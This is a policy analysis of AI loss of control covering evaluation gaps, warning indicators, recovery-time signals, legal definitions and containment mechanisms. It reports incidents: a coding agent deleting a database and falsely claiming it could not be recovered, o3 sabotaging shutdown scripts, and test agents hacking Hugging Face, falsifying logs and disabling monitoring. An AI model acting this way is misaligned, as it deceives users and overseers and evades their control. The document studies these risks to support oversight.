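External validity was the most consistent weakness. Of the 25 scores for it, 24 were "proceed with caution" and one was "insufficient". Uuk and colleagues suspect that responsible researchers cannot do much better for the most dangerous properties. The only fully realistic test of whether an AI system could escape and survive on the open internet is to let it try, so researchers have to use less realistic tests for the properties where a wrong answer would matter most.

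### What the tests leave out

All eight properties are properties of AI systems, and none concerns whether people could stop a system that had begun to resist them or manage without it afterwards. A model might be easy to remove from a company with well-rehearsed backups and almost impossible to remove from one without them, but it would get the same rating at both. The review also leaves out passive loss of control.

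Even strong evidence for all eight properties would not show where the point of no return is. Uuk and colleagues did not combine their verdicts into a single estimate, because nobody has a validated model of how the properties interact. A system that deceives very well but cannot copy itself may be less dangerous than one that does both moderately well.

Researchers could test recovery by releasing an AI agent into an isolated copy of a company's network and asking engineers to remove it and restore normal service. If they repeated the exercise with each new model, they could see whether removal was taking longer or failing more often. The copy would be easier to clean than the internet, but the exercise would still measure recovery directly.

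### Warnings that arrive late

The review covers models from mid-2025 or earlier, which were more than a year old when it appeared. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that models increasingly suspect they are being tested. The verdict that situational awareness is weakly implausible therefore looks out of date, and good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it was.

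Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers newer models and separately considers reversible and irreversible threats from the company's internal use of AI. It concludes that Anthropic would likely mitigate catastrophic harm from either if the cause was misalignment that the company knew about or that appeared only in certain contexts. For misalignment that was both unknown and pervasive, it rates mitigation only "somewhat likely". A "likely" rating is less reassuring for an irreversible threat than for a reversible one, because the company could not learn from a failure and try again.

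In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk was low as of July. They agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training were good enough, so this reassurance will not last as models improve. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

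METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations even for people who saw it.

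Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company's models of 15 July, 113 days earlier, had plausibly already crossed it, although METR agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low. At twice the earlier pace, 113 days bring as much progress as 226 days did before. An early warning threshold is meant to leave a margin for such delays, but the margin has to grow as progress speeds up.

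People can also be slow to notice an incident that has already happened. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests that a configuration error had connected to the internet. The company found three by having AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed the fourth, from January 2026, which the company discovered only in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

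Anthropic took about seven months to find the incident, even though it had a written record of everything the model did in January. A government trying to work out whether its ministries could still function without AI would have no such record.

More frequent inspections could shorten these delays. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot that covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over four weeks. Inspectors would have to repeat the exercise regularly to see a trend. That may be difficult, since Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that rapid development and sharply rising computing costs were already putting pressure on evaluators.

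### Seven indicators

Intelligence agencies have long faced a similar problem. During the Cold War, US analysts drew up lists of developments, such as a build-up of military equipment, that might precede an attack, and then watched for them. The Institute for Security and Technology adapted this method to AI in February 2026. It calls a behaviour worth watching for an "indicator" and a documented case of it an "indication". Its seven indicators are:

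- scheming, or secretly pursuing a goal while appearing to follow instructions;
- manipulation, especially of vulnerable users or the people in charge of a system;
- deception, by false statements or by leaving out important facts;
- self-preservation, such as resisting shutdown or hiding errors to avoid correction;
- acquiring resources without permission, such as access to restricted networks;
- goal misgeneralisation;
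- drift, in which a system's good behaviour gradually degrades after release.

The institute combines these into warning levels. At Level 1, indications appear only in research. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use, and Level 3 consistent patterns across several deployments. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At Level 5, control mechanisms have failed, corrective measures do not work, and people suffer large-scale harm. The scheme also marks a line beyond which systems "cannot be restored to safe states without destructive measures", which means recovery would be destructive but still possible.

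Even a well-documented case is hard to assign to a level. In the 2025 database incident, the coding assistant deleted its user's data, then created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely claimed that nobody could undo the deletion. The institute links this case to three indicators: deception, self-preservation and scheming. The case also involved concealment and measurable harm, so it shows three of the four signs of Level 4. The scheme does not make clear whether Level 4 requires all four signs or only one, so the case may or may not qualify. The institute describes the incident as quickly contained and takes no position on the current level of risk.

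Some indicators would also raise false alarms. The institute counts insecure code as a case of goal misgeneralisation, citing a study that found vulnerabilities in about 12% of more than 7,700 AI-generated files. Human programmers write insecure code too, and a rise in that percentage might only mean that people were giving AI harder work. Sabotage of shutdown is a better indicator because it concerns whether people can stop a system. Palisade Research found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 early trials. Clearer instructions reduced the sabotage, though some models still did it.

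The Institute for Security and Technology expects loss of control to emerge gradually, as AI gains influence over social and economic decisions. But its seven indicators all describe what AI systems do, so they would miss changes in the institutions around those systems. For example, the warning level would stay at 0 if a tax office dismissed everyone who could calculate a tax bill and relied on software that worked perfectly.

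Kulveit and colleagues proposed measures such as AI's share of major corporate decisions. These would show the change at the tax office, but not whether the office could change back. Testing that would require observing how well the office recovers from small disruptions.

### Recovery that slows down

As some systems approach certain kinds of threshold, they take longer and longer to recover from small disturbances, which can give warning of a large change. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Marten Scheffer and colleagues, 2009) describes this effect, called critical slowing down, with examples from ecosystems, climate, medicine and finance. Similarly, if a bowl gradually flattens, a marble inside it takes longer to roll back to the centre after each nudge, though it still gets there.

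Suppose a hospital measures its backlog of patients each month, and x is the difference from the normal backlog. A simple model is

x next month = a × x this month + a new shock

where a, between 0 and 1, is the share of a disturbance that remains after a month. If the shocks are independent and have variance s², the variance of x is

s² / (1 − a²)

When a is 0.5, half of a disturbance disappears in one month and the variance is 1.33s². When a is 0.9, this takes about six and a half months and the variance is 5.26s², so the backlog's swings are about twice as large even though the shocks are no bigger. The correlation between one month's backlog and the next is a, so it rises too. An observer could therefore look for slower recovery, larger swings or a stronger correlation from month to month.

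Institutions could look for slower recovery by holding drills. A hospital might switch off its AI scheduling system for a day every three months and record how long the staff took to clear the backlog. If that time rose from two days to three and then to six, the hospital would be getting worse at coping without AI, even if its everyday performance was improving.

Park and colleagues' model of dependence on AI implies the same kind of slowing. Near the state in which people keep all their skill and delegate nothing, a small rise in delegation shrinks at a rate of γ(1 − K) per step, where K is the AI's capability relative to human experts and γ is 0.5 in the paper's baseline. Half of the rise therefore disappears in ln 2 / [0.5(1 − K)] steps, a time that lengthens as K approaches 1.

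| AI capability K | Steps for half of a small rise in delegation to disappear |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.8 |
| 0.85 | 9.2 |
| 0.95 | 28 |
| 0.99 | 139 |

Recovery slows without limit as K approaches 1, where the skilled state stops being stable. But someone who tested only people's skill would see no warning, because once delegation is back near zero, half of a small loss of skill returns in about 14 steps, whatever the value of K.

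The slowing may also be too slight to notice in time. In Park and colleagues' simulation, random variation causes skill to collapse when K is around 0.85. At that value, half of a small rise in delegation still disappears within about nine steps.

Scheffer and colleagues noted that a rare extreme event can push a system into a new state without the system gradually approaching a threshold, in which case there may be no warning. The release of a much better AI model might have this effect, since it could raise K substantially in a day. False alarms are also possible, for example if the hospital's staff take longer to clear a backlog because of a flu outbreak.

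The method also needs a lot of data. With *n* measurements, the standard error of an estimate of *a* is roughly the square root of (1 − *a*²)/*n*. If *a* is 0.8 and the hospital has five years of quarterly figures, *n* is 20 and the standard error is about 0.13. The hospital could not reliably distinguish 0.8 from 0.9, even though a disturbance lasts about twice as long at 0.9. With monthly figures, the hospital would need 20 years to reduce the error to 0.04, and by then it would be using very different AI. Deliberate drills are more promising than passive records because the staff know when each disturbance began and how large it was.

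### Why slowing does not give a date

Climate scientists have much longer records than anyone has for AI, but they still cannot reliably predict from them when a tipping point will occur. In *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components from historical data* (2024), Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues used different sets of observations to extrapolate the apparent loss of stability in the Atlantic circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water north. The predicted date of collapse ranged from 2050 to 8065.

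They gave three reasons for the uncertainty. Extrapolation assumes that the system will keep changing as it has so far. A single series of measurements, such as sea temperatures in one region, may not represent the whole system. The records also have gaps, and the methods scientists use to fill them can create or hide a trend.

All three problems apply at least as strongly to AI. The technology changes from one release to the next, the backlog in one hospital is weak evidence about a country, and organisations rarely record how they would manage without AI. The first problem would remain even with perfect data. Suppose K rises by 0.05 a year in Park and colleagues' model, and observers measure how quickly small rises in delegation shrink. The rate is 0.20 per step when K is 0.60 and 0.15 two years later, when K is 0.70. A straight line through these points reaches zero after another six years.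 But the simulated collapse happens at a K of about 0.85, which would be reached after three years.

The method still has some value. Ben-Yami and colleagues objected to predicting dates, which is harder than detecting that a system is becoming less stable. A government that learned its agencies were recovering more slowly from each drill would have good reason to preserve human skills, even if it could not tell whether the point of no return was three or thirty years away.

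### How to find out whether a sign works

A fair test of a warning sign would name the sign, the threshold and the deadline in advance, because warning signs are easy to find after an event. For example, researchers might predict that a department whose recovery time doubles between two annual drills will, within two years, be unable to return to human operation. They would then follow many departments and count how often the prediction was right.

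Some of the cases could come from smaller losses of control that people later reversed. For each, investigators could ask what was visible beforehand and how long recovery took. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes one case, in which AI agents in a cybersecurity test went beyond their task and used their internet access to act against real people. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and rethought its test design. It had reported the incident in August, and by 1 October it was able to resume most of its testing. Other cases include Klarna's return to hiring people and the end of the July break-in at Hugging Face.

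Researchers would need to study small losses that turned out to be permanent as well as cases that ended in recovery, because a warning sign has to distinguish between the two. For example, if a company dismisses its engineers and can never rebuild the team, its loss is permanent, but the rest of society can still learn from it.

Suppose researchers follow 40 departments, and eight prove unable to return to human operation. If a warning sign appeared in seven of those eight and in four of the other 32, it would be a fairly good predictor, since seven of its 11 alarms were right. If governments then used the same sign for whole countries, and only one of 200 countries was approaching a point of no return, the sign would probably identify that country but would also raise about 25 false alarms. An alarm would therefore justify more drills and a closer look, but not shutting down the power grid.

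Active loss of control would need a harder version of the test. An AI system trying to avoid correction might learn which sign people were watching and cooperate in every drill. Researchers could have a team of people or a separate AI system try to hide the sign, and see whether observers still noticed the danger. They could also compare several signs that are hard to fake at the same time, such as recovery times, independent records of network access, and Cotra's count of the people needed to keep AI running.

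If signs chosen in advance did no better than guesswork in several dozen small trials, there would be little reason to trust them for humanity as a whole. If they did much better, the main remaining doubt would be whether a far more capable AI system would show the same signs.

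## Whether the definitions in law give clear verdicts on real incidents

The European Union and several US states have given AI developers duties that depend on whether people have lost control of a model, or might lose it, even though there are no reliable warning signs yet. Officials therefore need definitions that let them answer yes or no for a particular event.

### The European code of practice

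The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* gives developers a way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) treats loss of control as the risk that people will lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Developers who sign the code must always assess this risk and three others, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They estimate how likely and how severe each risk is, decide whether that level is acceptable, and add safeguards until it is.

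This definition covers temporary losses as well as permanent ones. The word "irreversible" appears in the rules for reporting incidents, which the law firm BCLP summarises in *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Developers have two days to report that a model has caused a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. Here "irreversible" describes the disruption, so the rule applies whether or not anyone has lost control of the model. The rule is hard to apply literally because engineers may not know two days into a blackout whether they can repair the grid, and the disruption is reversible if they later succeed.

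### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires developers of the most advanced ("frontier") models to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. An analysis for the California State Assembly and a commentary by Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, between them set out the four kinds of incident:

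1. Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

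California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*). New York and Illinois define critical safety incidents the same way.

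SB 53 does not define loss of control or require it to be irreversible. Under the third clause, an official mainly has to establish the injury. If a model escaped its developer's control for a year without hurting anyone, the developer would have nothing to report under that clause.

### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a much broader definition in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). A "loss-of-control scenario" is one in which an AI system does any one of seven things:

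- acts against its instructions or programming;
- deviates from rules that its designers or operators set;
- changes operating rules or safety constraints without permission;
- operates beyond its intended scope;
- pursues goals that its designers or operators did not intend;
- subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms;
- otherwise behaves unpredictably in a way that harms humanity.

Only the last condition requires harm, and none requires the loss of control to be irreversible. A chatbot that writes 210 words when its user asked for 200 meets the first condition, because it has acted against its instructions.

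The bill would have the Department of Energy test how likely advanced AI systems are to cause "adverse AI incidents", a category that includes loss-of-control scenarios and attempts to bring them about. It does not require anyone to report actual incidents. Developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 calculations would have to take part in the testing. Those who refused could not release their systems and would pay at least $1 million a day. A definition this broad does less harm in a testing programme than in an emergency law, because testers can record a trivial act of disobedience and continue testing.

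The bill has made little progress. In June 2026, LegisLetter's tracking page *S. 2938* (2025) still listed the bill's referral to a Senate committee on 29 September 2025 as the latest action. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes first. A newer federal proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines critical safety incidents by four separate triggers. Three of them require no harm, according to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*, and developers would have 72 hours to report an incident.

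### Company policies

AI companies' own thresholds mostly concern what a model can do. Stix and colleagues note that some companies have promised to assess abilities that a model could use to "undermine human control", a phrase from Google DeepMind's 2025 policy. Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research is also about ability. These thresholds therefore can't be used to decide whether people lost control in a particular incident, since a model can cross one without disobeying anyone, or delete somebody's files while still below it.

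OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, reserved its closest tracking for risks whose severe harm would be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Permanence here refers to the harm rather than the loss of control, and immediate harm qualifies even if it can be repaired. Since the July break-in, OpenAI has also created a framework for identifying when agents act against the company's instructions or goals, according to a spokesperson cited in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). This framework is closer to the Senate bill because it is based on what agents do.

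### The deleted database

In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database against the orders of its user, the investor Jason Lemkin. Lemkin recovered the data, although the agent had reported that recovery was impossible.

Under the Senate bill, this is plainly a loss-of-control scenario, since the agent acted against its instructions. It is not a critical safety incident under SB 53, because nobody was injured, the damage was far below $1 billion, and the agent misled its user rather than the developer of the underlying model. The EU definition is harder to apply. The agent ignored an order, so Lemkin could not "reliably" direct it, though he could still stop it. But one failure is weak evidence about reliability, and the code does not specify how many failures would be enough.

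The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* counts an incident as loss of control only if AI systems are outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Lemkin's case clearly does not meet this definition. But an investigator who believed the agent would have recorded the damage as permanent, so someone other than the AI system involved needs to check claims that something is irreversible.

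### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI investigating for METR and the research group Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* found that about 1,200 agents had used a shared, unauthorised message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. The agents ran their own code on dozens of its servers and, according to OpenAI, downloaded four private code repositories.

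The agents were trying to pass the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out how to forge the answers, but they believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the main motive for the attack was to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal solutions. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions, which it calls a primary driver. The scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

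People regained control in stages. Many agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not establish, and Hugging Face cut off the rest the next day. KQED reported that Hugging Face did this without OpenAI's help, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests. Meanwhile, agents had turned to OpenAI's internal systems, and on 19 July they gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. A security alert that day led staff to investigate and begin stopping the tests, and on 20 July they found the link to Hugging Face. By 23 July OpenAI had reported that all work with that family of models was shut down, but it found one more version running and stopped it on 29 July.

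OpenAI could have switched the agents off at any time, but for 11 days after the message board reappeared on 8 July, the people who could do so did not realise they needed to. OpenAI had lost control during those days on Norbert Wiener's account, in which control requires learning in time that one must act. It would still have had control under a definition that requires only that people be able to shut the models down.

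The main dispute is about what OpenAI should have known earlier. In late May, an internal team had seen agents using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff traced another alert to the same kind of test and decided they did not need to stop it. After the agents caused an outage on 4 July, staff fixed the weaknesses they had found, and testing resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described these as warnings the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI has replied that the message board's importance was not apparent to the leaders handling the July outage. It accepts, with hindsight, that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

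California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. Boone reports that Bonta alleges the company knowingly developed advanced models without necessary safeguards and misled the public about safety. The suit calls this a public nuisance and asks the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI answered that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

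The independent investigation cannot settle this dispute because it covered only 26 June to 13 July, and its terms excluded OpenAI's safeguards and response. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that what OpenAI knew, and when, was still an open question.

### Why California did not require a report

At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. Because there were no injuries and the damage was limited, only the fourth clause, on deception, could apply. Arnold and Llerena had examined that clause in July and thought it arguably did not apply, but they found some uncertainty in every part of it.

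The first part requires deception of the developer. When Arnold and Llerena wrote, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. Wijk and colleagues later found that about 7% of the agents whose records they examined had falsified some of those records, so that an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The falsification they saw was all small in scale, and the agents said they were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether fooling a developer's scorer counts as deceiving the developer.

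The exception for evaluations probably does not apply, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skill on set tasks, not whether agents would deceive OpenAI or attack an outside company.

Arnold and Llerena thought the last part, a demonstration of materially increased catastrophic risk, would be the hardest to satisfy. Most improvements in AI raise the possible consequences of its actions, and this attack fell far short of killing 50 people or destroying $1 billion of property. But hundreds of agents had organised the attack without human direction, and OpenAI itself called it a "warning shot" for the world, which is hard to reconcile with the view that it showed no material increase in risk.

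A later discovery fits the fourth clause better. Bonta's suit cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The evaluation exception matters less here because the agents were doing actual work when this happened. Someone would still have to judge whether they had used deception and whether the episode showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

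### An economy that cannot run without AI

In an advanced case of gradual disempowerment, a country's banks, hospitals, farms and tax offices might all depend on AI. Every system would follow its instructions and shut down when told to. But the people who once did this work would have retired, and the country could not feed itself if the systems stopped for a month.

People can direct, modify and shut down each model, so the EU definition does not apply. This holds even if one argues that nobody can shut down a system when doing so would cause a famine, because the code asks developers to assess their own models, and the country's dependence comes from all of them together. SB 53 does not apply either, because there is no injury and no deception.

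The systems also meet none of the Senate bill's seven conditions for loss of control. The bill might still cover them as an adverse incident, a category that includes a "significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". The definition in the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* nearly covers the case. Managing without AI would be extremely costly, but the definition also requires the systems to be outside anyone's control, and they are not.

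| Definition | Deleted database | Hugging Face break-in | Economy that depends on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Unclear: the agent ignored an order, but its user could stop it | Unclear: OpenAI could stop the agents, but only once it noticed them | No: people can direct, modify and shut down every model |
| SB 53 (reportable incident) | No: it injured nobody and did not deceive the developer | No, according to the state; arguable under the deception clause | No: there is no injury or deception |
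| Senate bill | Yes: the agent acted against its instructions | Yes: the agents went beyond their task and got round restrictions | No: every system obeys, though another heading might cover the case |
| 2026 *International AI Safety Report* | No: the user recovered the data | No: people regained control within weeks, without extreme cost | No: the systems obey, though replacing them would be extremely costly |

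The break-in might also have required a report in Europe as a serious cybersecurity breach, whether or not it was a loss of control, if the code covered the models involved. Most of the activity came from a model that OpenAI never intended to release. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that roughly 5% came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which was commercially available in a version with more safeguards.

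The four definitions agree only about the dependent economy, the case from which people would find it hardest to recover. The definitions that give the clearest verdicts on the two real incidents depend on something easier to establish than control, such as an injury or a broken instruction. None of the three legal texts would help a court decide whether people had permanently lost control.

### Broad and narrow definitions

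A narrow definition helps regulators because companies know when they must report and officials receive fewer trivial reports. The Office of Emergency Services defended SB 53 on these grounds, telling Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident" at an AI company reportable. But with such a definition, the state may learn about a dangerous pattern only after people are hurt. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan also complained that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. When companies file no reports, officials cannot easily tell whether nothing has happened or companies are interpreting the clauses in their own favour.

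Arnold and Llerena add that conditions like those in the fourth clause are hard to apply because a company often cannot tell whether an incident involved deception or showed a greater risk until somebody has investigated it, yet reports are meant to inform the people who can investigate. They would keep loss of control and deception as sufficient but not necessary reasons to report. Under their proposal, companies would also report events that were unexpected, revealed advanced abilities in areas such as hacking or biology, or exposed a failure of safety or security. Since the break-in, OpenAI has itself asked California to strengthen the law, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

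Broad reporting would produce many false alarms, but how much they matter depends on what a report triggers. Suppose that in one year 2,000 events fit a broad definition, and 12 of them are early stages of something serious. A narrow definition catches three of the 12, all after somebody has been hurt. If an official takes two hours to read each report under the broad definition, reading all of them takes 4,000 hours, or a year's work for a little over two full-time staff. That is a small amount of work for finding the other nine serious cases. If every report instead triggered an emergency shutdown, 1,988 shutdowns would be needless, and the broad definition would be indefensible.

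So it makes sense to use a broad definition for short notices and a narrow one for investigations and emergency powers. Arnold and Llerena make a similar proposal, and suggest that companies could combine minor incidents in periodic, anonymised reports. The weakness is that somebody has to recognise which of the 2,000 notices matter. The OpenAI staff who saw several of the relevant warnings in May and June did not understand what they meant.

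### A record that could settle the argument

METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to have the most serious ones investigated in depth, preferably by independent researchers. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens more across the major companies. Comparing definitions would require each entry to give the dates when the behaviour began and when people noticed, understood and stopped it. Each entry would also need to record the harm, the effort needed to regain control, and whether the AI system had hidden anything. Reviewers who did not know how an incident ended could then mark the first date on which it met each definition.

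The July case shows how the scoring would work. Agents in training had reached the internet without permission by 26 May, so the Senate bill's definition applied at least 46 days before agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. The EU's rule on cybersecurity breaches could have led to a report only after OpenAI learned of its agents' role on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. If California's officials are right, SB 53 would never have led to a report.

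The log would also have to include episodes that resembled late May but led to nothing serious, to show how often such warnings are false alarms. If one such episode in five led to something serious, a regulator should want to hear about all of them. If only one in 50,000 did, the broad definition would need narrowing, perhaps to cases in which several agents act together or an agent interferes with monitoring. Companies hold most of the records needed to estimate this rate, but a company that expects a lawsuit has reason to log few episodes. Regulators would therefore need the power to inspect a random sample of the original records and count the episodes missing from the log.

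## Mechanisms meant to keep outcomes reversible, and how each could be tested

A regulator that learns of a dangerous pattern in time still needs a way to act on it. The main proposals are to limit what AI systems can do, prepare to shut them down in an emergency, build the capacity to halt AI development, and run institutions so that they can reverse a decision to use AI. People can try most of these safeguards on a small scale, which makes them easier to test than a forecast about humanity's future.

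### Limiting what an AI system can reach

Researchers do not agree on which abilities an AI system would need to cause a loss of control, or how much of each. Stix and colleagues therefore advise officials to control what surrounds the system (its deployment context, affordances and permissions), since this does not require settling that question.

The deployment context is the system's job and where it does it. An AI system that transcribes old documents for an army is much less risky than one that helps the same army choose targets. Affordances are a system's means of acting, such as an internet connection. Permissions are what its operators authorise it to do with those means. For example, a system might have access to a social media site but permission only to read it.

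Officials would first ask whether the context is high-stakes, meaning that a malfunction could do severe harm and spread before anyone could respond. Stix and colleagues count critical infrastructure, the military and AI research as high-stakes. For each affordance, officials would ask whether the task needs it and what else it would make possible. A system that can open cloud accounts and manage passwords could give itself more computing power or wider access. Officials would then limit the system's permissions to what the task requires, a long-standing rule in computer security, and repeat the review at set intervals. Stix and colleagues would rule out a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons.

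Tight permissions make some mistakes impossible, so nobody has to reverse them. The coding agent that deleted Jason Lemkin's database could not have done so with read-only access. Testers could find unnecessary permissions by removing permissions one at a time and checking whether the system can still do its job. They could also release a capable agent into an isolated copy of the network and see whether it gets past its limits. The second test matters more, because OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face from an evaluation that was supposed to isolate them.

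Stix and colleagues doubt that such limits will last, because competition rewards companies that loosen them and because a more capable system might persuade people to grant it wider access. Repeating the first test every year would at least reveal any loosening. If a company's agents had three unnecessary permissions one year and 12 the next, an inspector could ask the company to explain the increase.

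### Three boundaries

Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, propose three firmer limits:

1. AI systems have no authority over decisions that would be very costly to reverse, such as using military force or releasing self-copying code.
2. AI systems have no direct control over critical resources, such as weapons, energy controls and large computing clusters.
3. AI systems cannot expand their own permissions, abilities or number of copies faster than a small fixed rate, unless an outside body approves.

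Their best argument for such limits is that small risks add up, so a company that looks only at the error rate per action could overlook a large total risk. If each of N independent actions has a probability p of causing an irreversible loss, the probability of at least one such loss is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For an AI system that takes 10,000 actions a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of causing such a loss, that probability is about 1% over a day and 97% over a year.

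Shu and Wei also offer a theorem, which states that people stay in charge as long as all three boundaries hold. It compares decision-makers, whether human institutions or AI systems, by their "control mass":

control mass = rate × impact × reach × φ

Rate is how often they make decisions, impact is how much each decision matters, and reach is how many places it affects. The last term, φ, is the share of decisions that take effect without anyone else being able to reverse them. According to the theorem, no AI system can have as much control mass as the most powerful human institution.

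The proof largely assumes its conclusion. The first boundary sets φ to zero for irreversible decisions, and the other two keep critical resources and expansion under human control. People have the most authority over these matters only because the boundaries already deny it to AI.

The theorem can fail outside the areas that the boundaries protect. Suppose a government committee makes two decisions a week, each with an impact of 100 and a reach of 10, and nobody can overrule it. Its control mass is 2 × 100 × 10 × 1 = 2,000. An AI system makes 10,000 minor decisions a week, each with an impact and a reach of 1, and half of them go unreviewed. Its control mass is 10,000 × 1 × 1 × 0.5 = 5,000, although it has crossed none of the boundaries. Shu and Wei avoid this result by counting only the protected areas, but a country could lose a good deal of control through minor decisions that nobody reviews.

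The boundaries may still be worth having, but Shu and Wei expect them to erode in real organisations. A company might first let the AI recommend actions, then let it carry out the low-risk ones, handle exceptions, and finally manage its own passwords. Each step saves money, but the company becomes less able to go back as it cuts staff and redesigns its work around the AI.

They also warn that a person who merely approves an AI system's proposals under time pressure is not in control. They suggest measuring how often people override the AI, but a low rate is ambiguous because the AI may usually be right. A company could test whether reviewers catch bad proposals by mixing deliberately bad ones in with the real ones. If reviewers approved 45 of 50 bad proposals, their review would provide little actual oversight.

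### An irreversibility budget

Several minor actions can together do something that nobody can undo. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes an "irreversibility budget" to prevent this in military AI agents. Each action gets a score from 0 to 1. A database lookup scores 0 because it changes nothing, and transmitting an order to release a weapon scores 1. The agent adds up its scores, and when the total reaches a limit set by the commander, it has to pause until a person authorises it to continue.

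Suppose the limit is 0.8. Ten actions that score 0.02 each bring the total to 0.2. One more action, scored 0.7, raises it to 0.9, so the agent has to pause, but only after taking the action that mattered most. If it had taken that action first, it would have paused after the fifth minor one, when the total reached 0.8, and the commander would have had to approve the other five.

Checking the total before each action would be safer. The agent would then have to ask permission when its total was still 0.2, because the next action would take it over the limit. Sahoo partly provides for this by requiring agents to show commanders their planned actions and the projected total.

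Adding up scores also misses combined effects. Suppose an army has only two copies of a map of a minefield. Deleting either copy might score 0.05, since the other would remain. Deleting both would use only 0.1 of the budget, even though the map would be lost for good. Addition can overstate damage too. An agent that fired ten times at a bridge would use ten times as much of the budget as one that fired once, even if the first shot destroyed the bridge.

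One remedy would be to score each action by how much it lowers the chance of recovery at that moment. If the chance of recovering the map is 1 with two copies, 0.98 with one and 0.05 with none, the first deletion scores 0.02 and the second 0.93. The scores add up to the overall fall in the chance of recovery, whatever order the actions come in. But somebody would have to estimate that chance for every situation the agent might encounter.

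Sahoo adds a budget for the whole group to deal with one kind of combined effect, in which many agents each do a little damage. In an imaginary mission with eight surveillance drones, each drone has a budget of 5 and the group has a budget of 25, so the group would have to pause well before every drone had used up its own budget.

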